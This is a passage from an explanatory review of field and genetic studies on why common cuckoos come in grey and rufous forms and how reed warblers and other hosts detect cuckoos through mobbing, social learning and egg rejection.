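If males learn, the rare colour has an advantage that shrinks as it spreads, so both colours can persist. If males instead largely ignored rufous females because of a fixed resemblance to juveniles, the advantage of being rufous would grow as the colour spread. The same number of males would be chasing fewer grey females, and each grey female would suffer more. This would continue until one colour replaced the other.

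Lee and colleagues nevertheless favour the explanation that rufous females benefit from resembling juveniles. The males they studied recognised both colours as mates and differed only in their persistence towards them, which the researchers think learned recognition does not explain well. They also point out that rufous females are rare in most populations, although learning by males should maintain both colours. They accept that both processes could operate. The resemblance would fool males at first, but males would learn to recognise rufous females once these became common enough. Together, the two processes could maintain both colours in one population.

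Resembling a juvenile could also preserve both colours without any learning. If rufous females do better only where males harass females a lot, birds moving between populations could keep both colours present across a wider area.

Testing males at Apaj in Hungary should help separate these possibilities, because they have plenty of experience with rufous females. If males learn, they should treat the colours alike there, but if they avoid anything that looks like a juvenile, they should still prefer grey. Moskát and colleagues played female calls there beside a grey or rufous decoy, and used a collared dove decoy with dove calls as the control. They watched for four minutes and counted a trial as positive if a wild cuckoo called or moved near the decoy.

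| Decoy | Trials | Trials in which females responded | Trials in which males responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufous cuckoo | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Grey cuckoo | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Collared dove | 17 | 4 | 5 |

Neither male nor female cuckoos responded differently to the two colours. Moskát and colleagues had included females because a rare colour might also help a cuckoo get past rivals that guard their laying areas. They conclude that the two colours evolved for some purpose other than communication between cuckoos.

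The experiment does not establish that conclusion. The Korean males also approached decoys of both colours equally, and colour affected only how often they tried to mate with them. The males at Apaj never tried to mate with a decoy, so the Hungarian experiment could not detect such a difference. Calls may also have attracted the cuckoos before they could see the decoy's colour. If males learn, they should respond equally to both colours where neither is rare, but they would also do so if colour made no difference to cuckoos anywhere.

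Moskát and colleagues also suggest that hosts may find a rufous female harder to see in dim light. Cuckoos often lay late in the day, sometimes around sunset. This explanation involves neither males nor learning. It could make rufous plumage useful at some nests and times, but it would not explain why both colours survive unless grey plumage had an advantage at others.

### An old difference on the female chromosome

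The genetic evidence covers a much longer period than any field study. Merondun and colleagues compared grey and rufous females from Apaj, all of which use the same host, and traced the colours to the W chromosome, which only females carry. It matters that the females shared a host and a location, because cuckoos that specialise in different hosts, or live far apart, might differ in many genes unrelated to colour.

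Of about 5.5 million positions in the genome at which the birds varied, 13,042 had a clear statistical link with colour, and 99.8% of those lay on the W chromosome. A standard index of genetic difference, which runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for completely distinct ones, averaged 0.01 between the two colours on the ordinary chromosomes and 0.63 on the W. Grey and rufous females therefore belong to one interbreeding population but come from separate mother-to-daughter lines.

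The researchers then added the oriental cuckoo, which has the same two colours, to the comparison. Over most of the genome, the two species form separate groups. On the W chromosome, however, the birds group by colour, so a rufous common cuckoo's W is more like that of a rufous oriental cuckoo than that of a grey common cuckoo.

Merondun and colleagues estimated that the two lineages are at least a million years old, based on the date when the two species split. After adjusting for different mutation rates, they found that the colours differed 7.5 to 10.7 times as much on the W chromosome as the species did in the rest of the genome. The shared grouping by colour doesn't depend on the assumed generation time and mutation rate, though the dates do.

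Old variants can survive a split between species by luck, especially when the split is recent, so many parts of the cuckoo genome do not yet group neatly by species. The researchers examined 173,231 short stretches of the ordinary chromosomes to see how often luck had produced a grouping by colour like the one on the W chromosome. None gave that grouping majority support.

Luck is even less likely to have preserved two competing lineages of the W than of other chromosomes. A breeding pair of cuckoos has four copies of every ordinary chromosome but only one W, so chance should eliminate one of the W lineages sooner.

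Interbreeding could also have carried rufous plumage from one species to the other. If that had happened recently, the rufous lineage in the receiving species would descend from a few immigrant females and should show little genetic variation. But in the common cuckoo, the rufous and grey lineages are about equally varied, and the researchers found almost no sign of recent mixing between the species. They cannot rule out some mixing in the distant past.

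The remaining explanation is balancing selection, which is any selection that keeps more than one variant in a population. It would also fit the unusually high number of variants at intermediate frequencies on the W chromosome. But that pattern and the age of the lineages are not independent evidence, because two old lineages that never mix would produce much of the pattern, whatever had kept them both alive.

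A female cuckoo has only one W chromosome, so balancing selection cannot be maintaining the two colours by favouring females that inherit two different versions of a gene. It often works that way in other cases, such as the sickle-cell variant, one copy of which helps protect people against malaria. The most obvious alternative is that the rarer colour has an advantage. In LMU Munich's *Color variants in cuckoos* (2024), Jochen Wolf, one of the biologists behind the genetic study, calls the age of the variation a strong indicator that the rarer form always has an advantage, since otherwise the better form would normally replace the other.

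Selection can preserve two forms without a rarity advantage if each does better in different places or periods and birds keep moving between populations. For example, if one form of cuckoo hid best in woodland and the other in reeds, both could survive over a large enough range. The rufous share differs between England and Hungary, which is compatible with both this explanation and a rarity advantage that settles at different levels in different places.

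Even if being rare is an advantage, the pattern on the W chromosome would be the same whether hosts learn the common colour or males pursue it. Whatever the cause, it must have operated in some form for most of a million years, in the ancestors of both species and then in each separately. Hosts and habitats will have changed a good deal in that time, so the cause may have changed too.

The selection might not act on plumage colour at all. The W chromosome does not exchange material with another chromosome when cuckoos breed, so a daughter inherits it as a single block, together with the small amount of DNA in her mother's mitochondria. Selection for a useful variant anywhere in that block would therefore also spread the mother's colour. Merondun and colleagues note that the colour of cuckoo eggs, which selection by hosts certainly affects, also appears to pass down the female line. Selection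 for different eggs could therefore have helped both lineages survive, along with their plumage colours. This cannot fully explain why both colours persist at Apaj, where grey and rufous females live side by side and lay in the nests of the same host.

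## How long does learned vigilance last, and what does it cost?

If a rare colour protects a female cuckoo because warblers have learned to attack the common one, her advantage depends on how long they remember. It would be small if they forgot within days, because they would seldom be alert to either colour, and it could also shrink if they remembered for years, because they would have more chances to see their neighbours mob both. Staying alert also carries risks for the warblers, because mobbing can expose them to hawks and make their nests easier to find.

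### When is mobbing worth the risk?

Welbergen and Davies (2009) tested whether mobbing deters cuckoos in *Strategic variation in mobbing as a front line of defense*. They placed wooden cuckoos at 191 reed warbler nests and compared the pairs that mobbed with those that did not. Scientific American's *Mob Scene* reports that real cuckoos were three to four times less likely to lay in the nests of pairs that mobbed. Mobbing had this benefit where the risk of parasitism was high, but it seemed to attract cuckoos where parasitism was uncommon.

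That reversal may arise because a cuckoo's interest in a nest prompts mobbing, rather than because mobbing draws cuckoos in. Where cuckoos are rare, most warblers have little reason to mob, and the few that do may be the ones that have already seen a cuckoo near the nest.

Even if mobbing never attracts a cuckoo, it saves fewer broods where cuckoos are scarce. Suppose it divides the risk of parasitism by 3.5. Where the risk is 24%, mobbing would cut it to about 7% and save 17 broods in every 100, but where the risk is 1%, it would save less than one. If mobbing also led to the loss of five broods in every 100, for example by alerting predators, it would save more broods than it lost only where the risk of parasitism was above 7%.

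Many pairs in high-risk places did not mob at all. Welbergen told Scientific American that these may have been naive birds that could not yet tell a cuckoo from a sparrowhawk.

### Calls that a cuckoo can follow

In 1930 the Finnish ornithologist Jussi Seppä suggested that cuckoos find nests as if playing the children's game "hot and cold", because hosts call more intensely as the cuckoo gets closer. Marton, Fülöp and colleagues (2019), in *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention*, tested this idea on great reed warblers in Hungary.

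The researchers first provoked the warblers at their nests with a printed cuckoo and recorded alarm calls, and compared cuckoos' behaviour during the two minutes of alarm with the two minutes before. Female cuckoos were present in 14 of the 51 trials and males in 30. Both sexes called more, or flew towards the nest more, while the warblers were alarmed. But the cuckoos could have been reacting to the printed cuckoo, or to the warblers jumping about in the reeds.

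The next experiment therefore used only a loudspeaker. Females flew closer in 5 of 16 trials with warbler alarm calls and in none of 16 with collared dove calls. Males flew closer in 7 of 16 trials with alarm calls and 1 of 16 with dove calls. If the type of call made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time for each sex. Males do not lay eggs, so it is unclear why they come, but Marton and colleagues suggest that they may help females search.

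Sound could help cuckoos find great reed warbler nests, which are hard to see. When the team flew a drone past 16 nests, only one was visible in the footage, and no cuckoo had laid in it.

The cuckoos' flights towards a loudspeaker don't show that alarm calls lead them to lay in a nest. The team's evidence on laying is a correlation between parasitism and the alarm calls warblers gave when researchers visited their nests. Warblers that called were parasitised more, but as the team points out, an earlier visit from a cuckoo may have made them more alert. *Exploiting Nest Defense Behavior of Hosts* offers more direct evidence, though only from a single case. It describes a common cuckoo, caught on film, that used a gray bushchat's lunges and alarm calls to find its hidden nest and then laid there.

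These findings are compatible with the benefits of mobbing at Wicken Fen. A cuckoo already at the nest learns nothing from the owners' calls and may leave because of their attacks, but one still searching from a tree can learn from the calls roughly where the nest is. Mobbing should therefore backfire most for pairs that call at distant cuckoos.

### Do learners lose more nests to predators?

Predators can also hear a warbler's alarm. *Evolutionary significance of antiparasite, antipredator and learning phenotypes of avian nest defence* (Campobello and Sealy, 2018) examines whether reed warblers and yellow warblers raise more young if they defend their nests harder or learn to do so. Campobello and Sealy measured how strongly each pair responded to its first threat and how much that response grew after a simulated attack on the nest.

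Reed warblers that gave many rasping calls escaped parasitism more often, as did those whose rasping increased most between tests. This is some of the best evidence that learning to mob helps. But reed warblers also try to distract intruders by moving from perch to perch, and pairs that increased this behaviour lost slightly more nests to predators (*p* = 0.049). Campobello and Sealy suspect that the commotion drew other birds, which attracted the predators.

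This result is hard to explain by movement alone giving nests away, because the pairs that moved about most when they first saw a threat lost the fewest nests to predators. The *p*-value is also so close to the usual cut-off that the harm from increasing the response may be due to chance.

To weigh the benefits against the drawbacks, Campobello and Sealy estimated selection gradients, which measure how steeply the number of hatchlings rises or falls with a trait.

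| Species | Strong first response | Increase in response |
|---|---|---|
| Reed warbler | +0.11 | −0.17 |
| Yellow warbler | +0.23 | +0.15 |

None of the four estimates differs significantly from zero. For reed warblers, the standard error was 0.11 for both traits, so the true effect of learning could be harmful, negligible or slightly helpful. The yellow warblers' figures look more favourable, although no form of defence kept cowbirds out of their nests. Predators are the greater threat to yellow warblers, taking eggs from about 65% of their nests, compared with 29% of reed warbler nests.

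Counting hatchlings also leaves out what could be the largest cost, the loss of every later brood if a hawk kills the defender.

### Three decades of fewer cuckoos

If mobbing has drawbacks for warblers, they should do less of it when cuckoos become scarce, and at Wicken Fen they did. According to *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, cuckoos parasitised 24% of nests there in 1985 (Davies had earlier given 22%) and 1% in 2012. Reed warblers were as numerous as before, but there were far fewer female cuckoos.

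| | 1985–86 | 1997 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that mobbed a cuckoo dummy | 96% | – | 38% |
| Pairs that rejected an egg unlike their own | 74% | 25% | 19% |

The abstract gives somewhat different figures, with mobbing falling from 90% to 38% and egg rejection from 61% to 11%. In both sets of figures, both defences fell by at least 50 percentage points.

The warblers had not become more timid in general. In the late 1980s, 6 of 12 pairs mobbed a jay, and in 2002, 5 of 13 did. For a sparrowhawk, 3 of 11 pairs did so in the late 1980s and 6 of 24 between 2006 and 2008. These samples are small, but a drop in jay mobbing as steep as the drop in cuckoo mobbing would probably have been visible.

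Natural selection would take too long to produce such a decline, even if pairs inherited a fixed tendency to defend themselves and the defenders raised fewer young once cuckoos were scarce. By Davies's figures, pairs that try to reject eggs keep 10% fewer of their own when no cuckoo comes. If half the breeding birds each year were newcomers, there were no cuckoos at all, and young always behaved like their parents, the ratio of rejecters to accepters would shrink by 5% a year. At that rate, it would take about 40 years for rejecters to fall from 74% to 25%. If two thirds of the birds were newcomers, it would take about 30. The decline at Wicken Fen took 11 or 12 years, with some cuckoos still present.

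*Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* cites an earlier calculation with a more detailed genetic model, which also found the decline too fast for genetic change alone. Movement between populations might speed up the decline, since young reed warblers settle an average of 47 kilometres from where they hatched. But it also mixes genes, which makes it harder for the population in each fen to evolve its own level of defence. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* reports that reed warbler populations had a similar ability to recognise foreign eggs but differed in whether they rejected them, and rejected more when the risk of parasitism was relatively high.

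Individual birds can also change quickly. After watching neighbours mob a cuckoo, about 30% more pairs mobbed one themselves, which Thorogood and Davies consider similar to the long-term change. The decline is therefore most likely due to flexible behaviour.

Flexible behaviour could mean that experienced warblers relaxed when they stopped seeing cuckoos, or that they died and young birds never learned to recognise cuckoos. The second process would be fast, because with annual survival between 33% and 52%, only 0.4% to 4% of the adults alive when an area lost its last cuckoo would still be alive five years later. After that, the knowledge could persist only if warblers had passed it on, and young warblers cannot learn by watching their neighbours mob cuckoos if no cuckoos come.

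### Do warblers relax as the season goes on?

Parasitism at Wicken Fen used to fall during each breeding season as well as over the years. If warblers adjusted to risk week by week, they should have mobbed less as the season progressed. They rejected fewer odd eggs later in the season, but their mobbing did not detectably decline.

One possible reason is that a pair that loses its eggs in July may not have time to try again, as it would in May. Warblers could therefore defend late nests harder, cancelling out the effect of the falling risk of parasitism. *Reed Warbler Hosts Do Not Fine-Tune Mobbing Defenses During the Breeding Season* (2021) tested this idea in southern Finland, where cuckoos are common but the race that uses reed warblers is absent. Without a falling risk to offset it, mobbing should have increased as the short northern summer ran out.

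The warblers in Finland were about as likely to mob a cuckoo dummy late in the season as early on, and did so at 37 of 120 nests (31%). Mobbing also showed no seasonal change at an Italian site where cuckoos parasitised 16% of nests, but it was much more common there, at 81 of 103 nests (79%). The two teams scored mobbing differently, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The simplest explanation for the steady rate in Italy is that warblers that learn about cuckoos in spring stay alert until they migrate. But none of these studies followed individual birds through the season, so the rate could also have stayed steady because other changes offset each other. For example, older birds tend to arrive first and may defend their nests differently from later arrivals.

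The lack of seasonal change is one reason the evidence that warblers adjust their defences over days is much weaker than the evidence that they adjust them over years. Thorogood and Davies did find that pairs were more likely to mob, and to reject an odd egg, when parasitism was higher during the three days from the start of laying. But they pooled years with many cuckoos and years with few. In 1985 and 1986 alone, the relationship for egg rejection was similar but no longer statistically significant, and too few pairs failed to mob for them to test mobbing.

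They may also use cues that hardly change. *Direct and indirect assessment of parasitism risk* compared a parasitised site with one that had no cuckoos. The warblers mobbed cuckoo dummies less at the site without cuckoos, but at both sites they mobbed less the farther the nest was from a tree where a cuckoo could perch. A warbler that judges risk by its nest's distance from such a tree would have no reason to mob less in July.

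### Can neighbours bring back a lost defence?

Thorogood and Davies hoped that flexible defences would return quickly if cuckoos did, because some older or unluckier birds would still know about cuckoos and others could learn from them.

Warblers that live without cuckoo parasitism may ignore a cuckoo dummy because they have lost the defence, or because they can still learn it but have had no opportunity. Researchers could test this by trying to teach them to mob cuckoos. Chaumont, Langmore and Welbergen (2021), in *The ghosts of parasitism past*, wrote that they knew of no study that had tried this with former hosts, so researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

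*Relaxed selection diminishes social memory and expression of host defenses against cuckoos* (2026) reports such an attempt with reed warblers in Finland and Sicily. Selection is relaxed when a population's enemy has gone and its defences no longer bring a benefit. One population had lived apart from the parasite for about 100 years and the other for about 1,000. The 100-year population is probably the Finnish one, since it lies at the northern edge of the species' range.

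The researchers showed each pair a cuckoo dummy at its own nest, gave it social information about either a cuckoo or a control bird, and then showed it the dummy again. The control was a magpie in Finland, where they tested about 80 pairs, and a teal in Sicily, where they tested about 40. They expected the social information about cuckoos to reveal a defence that the birds had kept but were not using.

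The lesson increased mobbing only in the population with the shorter separation, and only among pairs that had mobbed the cuckoo before the lesson. At Wicken Fen, by contrast, lessons from neighbours led more pairs to mob, even after parasitism there had fallen to a low level. Learning from neighbours therefore seems to survive a few decades of scarce cuckoos better than a century without parasitism.

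Egg rejection did not return either. The team put a blue egg, which reed warblers should easily recognise as foreign, in each of 56 Finnish nests, and rejection stayed rare or absent whichever bird the lesson was about. Similar methods have raised rejection tenfold at parasitised sites. In the 2016 experiments at Wicken Fen, 5 of 18 pairs rejected an egg after cuckoos had appeared both at a neighbour's nest and at their own. If half the Finnish pairs had received the cuckoo lesson and responded at that rate, about eight would have rejected the egg, so the experiment was large enough to detect a recovery of that size.

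The result for Sicily is less certain. If half the pairs there received the cuckoo lesson and a third of those already mobbed, as in Finland, only six or seven pairs could have strengthened an existing response, and an increase could easily go unnoticed in so few. Comparing two populations also cannot show that the length of separation caused the difference, because Finland and Sicily differ in climate, predators and the origins of their warblers.

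Watching neighbours affected only the reed warblers that already treated the cuckoo as an enemy. This makes it less likely that reed warblers learn from scratch what a cuckoo is by watching neighbours. If they did, those that knew nothing about cuckoos should have gained the most from watching, as the young fairy-wrens did.

But the warblers that did not respond may not have lost the ability to recognise cuckoos. In the earlier example, a lesson and the sight of a cuckoo together multiplied the odds that the bird was a cuckoo by eight. A warbler that started with odds of 1 to 100, because no cuckoo had ever threatened its nest, would still put the probability at only 7% and would sensibly stay away. It would have learned just as much from its neighbours, but its behaviour would not show this.

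Repeated lessons could distinguish between the two explanations. Three or four should be enough to make warblers mob if they began with very low expectations, but more lessons would have no effect if they had lost the capacity to respond. Warblers would also get far more than one lesson if cuckoos came back and parasitised their nests every summer.

A population could plausibly lose its defence through natural selection within a century, although the decline at Wicken Fen was too fast to be explained that way. If the ratio of defenders to non-defenders fell by 5% a year, as in the calculation above, a population that started with 74% defenders would have fewer than 2% after 100 years, unless immigrants replaced them. Thorogood and Davies had expected the capacity for flexible defence to persist, because keeping it may be only a slight disadvantage and birds from parasitised areas bring the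 necessary genes. The Finnish results suggest that these factors do less to preserve it than they thought.

Whether a population without parasitism could recover its defences through learning therefore depends on how many birds still mob. In Finland about a third do, and their neighbours could make them fiercer, but the evidence so far gives no reason to expect that the other two thirds would quickly learn to mob. If cuckoos returned, many nests would probably be undefended for at least a few seasons.

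### Why do some former hosts keep their defences?

The Australian reed warbler, a close relative, has kept its defences even though cuckoos rarely lay in its nests. There are only 13 records of this, involving four cuckoo species, from 133 breeding seasons. The warblers still reject foreign eggs with some precision, which suggests that a brood parasite once used them regularly.

Chaumont and colleagues tested how the warblers responded to adult cuckoos at 35 nests near Sydney. They printed dummies of five Australian cuckoo species and a dove, and placed them one at a time about five centimetres from the nest. The warblers readily defended their nests in ways that make sense against brood parasites. But they did not distinguish between the cuckoo species, so the researchers could not tell from the experiment which one had parasitised the warblers' ancestors.

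The contrast with Finland and Sicily does not show that Australian warblers have better memories, because nobody knows when regular parasitism ended or which cuckoo was responsible. The warblers also live alongside several parasitic cuckoos that occasionally lay in their nests, so a few birds may still learn from experience. The researchers did not test whether the warblers learn from neighbours, so their result shows that the warblers kept a defence but not whether they can revive one.

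Other hosts have kept some defences and lost others. Chaumont and colleagues cite European songbirds that settlers took to New Zealand, without their cuckoo, about 130 years ago. These birds now show little aggression towards a stuffed common cuckoo, unlike their relatives in Europe. Whiteheads, small New Zealand songbirds, live without their usual cuckoo on the island of Tiritiri Matangi. *Loss of graded enemy recognition in a Whitehead population* reports that they call at a cuckoo dummy about as much as at an owl, which suggests that they still see the cuckoo as an enemy but no longer have a specific response to it. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* reports, by contrast, that red-billed leiothrixes rejected almost all foreign eggs within a day, whether or not cuckoos lived nearby.

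The harm a defence does to the host may explain part of this variation. A bird that can reliably recognise its own eggs loses nothing by staying ready to reject foreign ones, because without parasites it never finds any. Reed warblers sometimes reject their own eggs by mistake, so staying ready loses them young every year. Mobbing the wrong bird can be fatal, so selection should remove that defence sooner, and a population that has lost it will have fewer experienced birds for the young to watch.

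## What can hosts do when the parasite's appearance varies?

At Wicken Fen, a warning about grey cuckoos did not make reed warblers more likely to attack rufous ones. A host could defend itself against both by attacking anything that looks roughly like a parasite, or by looking for a feature that all parasites share whatever their colour. It could also inspect its eggs, which does not require recognising the adult. Researchers have found some evidence for each of these defences, though often in species other than the reed warbler.

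### Attacking every lookalike

The cuckoo finch is a small African brood parasite, and one of its main hosts is a warbler called the tawny-flanked prinia. Female cuckoo finches look very similar to the females of several weavers, common seed-eating birds that are harmless to prinias. In *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015) compared museum skins and found that the female's colours were closer to those of the weavers than to those of her nearest relatives, which live in similar grassland. Neither ancestry nor habitat easily explains the likeness, so it is probably aggressive mimicry.

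The team then tested 15 pairs of prinias in Zambia. One at a time, they placed dummies of a male and a female cuckoo finch, and a male and a female southern red bishop (one of the weavers), about a metre and a half from each nest. The prinias gave about as many alarm calls at the female bishop as at the female cuckoo finch, and mobbed the two for about equally long. They responded much less to the males of both species, which look quite different from the females.

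Seeing a female bishop also seems to make prinias more likely to reject an egg. At 51 nests, the team showed the pair one dummy and then swapped one of the pair's eggs for another prinia's. After a female cuckoo finch, 58% of 17 pairs rejected an egg, and after a female bishop, 62.5% of 16 pairs did. After a male bishop, only 38.9% of 18 pairs did. These figures alone are not strong evidence, because chance would produce a gap this large between the female dummies and the male about 15% of the time. The difference became statistically significant (*p* = 0.03) when the team allowed for how closely each foreign egg matched the pair's own in colour.

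Prinias treat bishops as cuckoo finches, which makes the disguise useless near the nest, but most of their alarms may be false. In a southern African bird atlas, the reporting rate was 1.3% for cuckoo finches and between 13.6% and 32.4% for the weavers. If ten weavers came near a nest for every cuckoo finch, ten out of eleven alarms would be false. The true share could be lower, because cuckoo finches, unlike weavers, seek out prinia nests.

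Prinias lose time, and sometimes an egg, to false alarms. In 2 of the 16 trials with a dummy female bishop, the pair threw out one of its own eggs instead of the foreign one. No pair made this mistake after seeing either of the other dummies. But all these nests contained a foreign egg, so the pairs were right to be suspicious. To measure the full harm of false alarms, researchers would have to show bishops to prinias whose clutches contained only their own eggs. Feeney and colleagues suggest that prinias tolerate these losses because cuckoo finches try to parasitise about 19% of nests at the site. Where the risk is lower, they expect prinias to ignore both cuckoo finches and female bishops more often.

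This defence works against a parasite that resembles something harmless, but it may not work against one with two forms that look different. The prinias' weak response to male cuckoo finches suggests that they attack a particular appearance rather than every member of the parasite's species. If some female cuckoo finches looked like males, prinias might leave them alone too.

To defend against both colours of common cuckoo, a reed warbler might have to attack anything shaped roughly like one, including sparrowhawks. Fork-tailed drongos can do this because they readily attack hawks. A reed warbler is much smaller and could be killed if it attacked even one sparrowhawk by mistake.

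### A feature that does not depend on plumage

A warbler could recognise both colours of cuckoo without attacking so many other birds if it relied on a cue other than plumage. The most promising is the cuckoo's yellow eyes.

For *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats*, Trnka, Prokop and Grim made stuffed birds with the front of a cuckoo and the rear of a dove, or the reverse, and painted the eyes of some cuckoos black. They set two dummies side by side at each of 54 great reed warbler nests in Slovakia. The warblers struck the dummy with a cuckoo's front more than the one with a cuckoo's rear, and struck yellow-eyed cuckoos more than black-eyed ones. The barred underparts had a small effect. The researchers point out that warblers usually arrive from above, where they can see a cuckoo's eyes but not much of its belly.

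Yan, Wang and colleagues tested the related Oriental reed warbler in north-east China (*Cuckoo eyes are an important identification cue for the Oriental reed warbler*, 2025). They placed printed dummies of cuckoos and turtle doves half a metre from the nest, facing it. Some dummies had tape over their eyes, and others had tape on the chest to check whether the tape itself affected the warblers. The table shows how many pairs mobbed or struck each dummy.

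| Dummy | No tape | Tape on the chest | Tape over the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo | 9 of 17 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 15 |
| Turtle dove | 4 of 18 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 15 |

Across the two groups of cuckoos with visible eyes, warblers attacked at 13 of 26 nests, compared with 2 of 15 when tape hid the eyes (*p* = 0.019). Warblers were no more aggressive towards a cuckoo with covered eyes than towards a dove.

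The tape may still explain part of this. The fairest comparison is between cuckoos with tape on the chest and cuckoos with tape over the eyes, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed about 15% of the time. The doves add little evidence, because warblers attacked them so seldom that covering their eyes could hardly reduce the attacks. A bird without visible eyes may also look less alive. The Slovak experiment is better evidence on this point, because its black-eyed cuckoos still had visible eyes.

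Neither experiment compared grey cuckoos with rufous ones. Yan and colleagues used only one kind of cuckoo dummy, so their results cannot show whether a warbler would recognise a cuckoo in unfamiliar plumage by its eyes. The two-colour experiment at Wicken Fen suggests that the eyes would not be enough for reed warblers. If those warblers had learned from their neighbours to attack anything with a cuckoo's eyes, what they learned about one colour should have carried over to the other, provided that the dummies' eyes were alike.

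Yellow eyes are a dangerous feature for hosts to rely on because sparrowhawks have them too. Trnka and colleagues suggest that yellow eyes may provoke warblers to attack where hawks pose little threat to them, but frighten them where hawks do pose a threat. Oriental reed warblers mob cuckoos but are wary of sparrowhawks, so they must also use other features to tell the two apart. A host that relied on the eyes alone would also be vulnerable to cuckoos with unusually dull eyes, although those cuckoos might look less like hawks.

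### Checking the eggs

A pair that fails to recognise the adult cuckoo can still save its brood by rejecting her egg. To do so, it needs to know what its own eggs look like, whatever the cuckoo's plumage. But reed warblers may check their eggs more critically when they know a cuckoo is nearby. In 2013 and 2014, Thorogood and Davies tested whether the warning of a cuckoo has to come from the pair's own nest, a neighbour's, or both.

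They showed each pair one wooden bird on a neighbour's territory, with the usual recorded mobbing calls, and another at the pair's own nest. Each bird was either a grey cuckoo or a green parrot, which gave four combinations. After showing the bird at the pair's own nest, the researchers used a felt-tip pen to draw forty small brown spots on one of the pair's four eggs. Three days later they checked whether the pair had thrown out an egg or deserted the clutch.

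| On the neighbour's territory | At the pair's own nest | Egg rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo | Cuckoo | Increased |
| Cuckoo | Parrot | No detectable increase |
| Parrot | Cuckoo | No detectable increase |
| Parrot | Parrot | Baseline |

Of the 82 pairs, 14 (17%) rejected an egg. The rejection rate differed significantly between the four groups (*p* < 0.001), entirely because pairs that had met a cuckoo in both places rejected eggs most often.

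These pairs had also met a cuckoo twice, which might have been enough by itself. Thorogood and Davies therefore ran a second experiment with 32 pairs, all of which met a cuckoo at least twice. One group met a cuckoo on the neighbour's territory, and both a cuckoo and a parrot at its own nest. The other met a parrot on the neighbour's territory and a cuckoo twice at its own nest. Eight pairs (25%) rejected an egg, and rejection was more common in the group that met a cuckoo in both places (*p* = 0.034). Pairs therefore get information from meeting a cuckoo on a neighbour's territory that they don't get from a second encounter at their own nest.

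Even after the full warning, most pairs kept the odd egg. Only 5 of the 18 pairs that met the neighbour's cuckoo first rejected an egg.

Thorogood and Davies suggest that reed warblers need both warnings because each is unreliable on its own. The bird at the nest might be a hawk, or a cuckoo that leaves without laying. A cuckoo at a neighbour's nest may never visit the pair's own.

Two weak warnings can justify rejecting an egg when one cannot. Cuckoos parasitised about 5% of nests in those two years, so the odds that a nest held a cuckoo's egg were 1 to 19. Suppose each warning triples the odds. One warning then raises the probability of parasitism to 14%, and both raise it to 32%. By Davies's earlier figures, a pair does better to accept a matching egg when that probability is below 19%, so it should reject one only after both warnings.

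The tripling is an assumed figure, and an egg with forty felt-tip spots is not a perfect match. But the same calculation may explain why a cuckoo at the nest was enough to increase rejection in the 1980s, when parasitism was more common. If the risk was 15%, one warning would have raised it to 35%.

Checking eggs can also protect pairs that are too wary to mob. In these experiments, such pairs were about as likely to reject an egg as pairs that mobbed, so a cuckoo cannot tell from a pair's attacks whether the pair will accept her egg. When a pair does mob, its calls may make neighbours more likely to reject an egg if the cuckoo visits them next.

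However, the check depended on the adult's appearance. If a pair saw neighbours mob a grey cuckoo but then failed to recognise a rufous one at its own nest, it would have only the neighbours' warning, which alone did not increase rejection. These experiments used only grey cuckoos, but researchers could test this by showing pairs a grey cuckoo on a neighbour's territory and a rufous one at their own nest.

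Great reed warblers seem to depend less on seeing the adult cuckoo. *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue* reports that pairs rejected the cuckoo's egg at 6 of 21 nests where they had not seen the adult, 15 of 33 where they had seen her once, and 5 of 16 where they had seen her more often. These differences were not significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial effect. The difference in background colour between the cuckoo's egg and the hosts' own eggs did predict rejection.

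Cuckoos parasitised an average of 76.5% of nests at that site. When parasitism is this common, hosts have good reason to suspect any odd egg, whether or not they have seen a cuckoo, so a female cuckoo's plumage may do little to protect her egg.

Hosts that check their eggs can reject the wrong ones. In the two Wicken Fen experiments, 4 of the 22 pairs that rejected eggs threw out at least one that the researchers had not marked. Davies says in *Neighborhood watch and more* (2016), a University of Cambridge account of the experiments, that most reed warblers have only one or two summers to breed, so losing a clutch by mistake is serious.

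Young birds may also be poor at recognising foreign eggs. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports that great reed warblers breeding for the first time in Hungary rarely rejected foreign eggs, while older birds rejected them more often. The older birds may have learned what their own eggs look like, but they may also have seen more cuckoos. Either way, the birds with the least experience of adult cuckoos also get the least protection from checking their eggs.

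### Eggs that are hard to forge

Checking eggs helps little if the cuckoo's egg looks just like the host's. Over many generations, hosts can overcome this if their own eggs become more varied, so that each female lays eggs of a consistent type that differs from her neighbours'.

Suppose hosts lay ten equally common types of egg, and cuckoos have evolved a perfect copy of each. Each female cuckoo still lays only one type, so if she chooses nests at random, her egg will match the clutch in one nest out of ten. If one type of host egg becomes more common, cuckoos that copy it will do better, and hosts that lay a rarer type will lose fewer broods. This is negative frequency-dependent selection again, but here the hosts benefit from being rare.

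Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, studied this defence in fork-tailed drongos and African cuckoos in Zambia. The eggs of both species range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. As populations, the two species' eggs are almost indistinguishable. A statistical method that assigned eggs to a species by colour and pattern was right about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

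The researchers replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo clutches with another drongo's egg, often choosing a similar one to make the task difficult. The drongos rejected 76 of these eggs and accepted 38. The overall difference in pattern between the foreign egg and the drongo's own predicted rejection better than any single feature did. A cuckoo therefore cannot avoid rejection by copying just one feature well.

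Lund and colleagues used these results to build a model of how drongos respond to real cuckoo eggs. They paired cuckoo and drongo eggs at random 1,000 times and calculated the chance of rejection for each pair. The model predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs. The predicted figure fell to 35.9% if eggs did not vary within either species, so that every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg and every drongo the average drongo egg.

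The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers had eggs from only 28 female cuckoos. The model also assumes that cuckoos do not seek out clutches that match their own eggs. A female that did would succeed more often.

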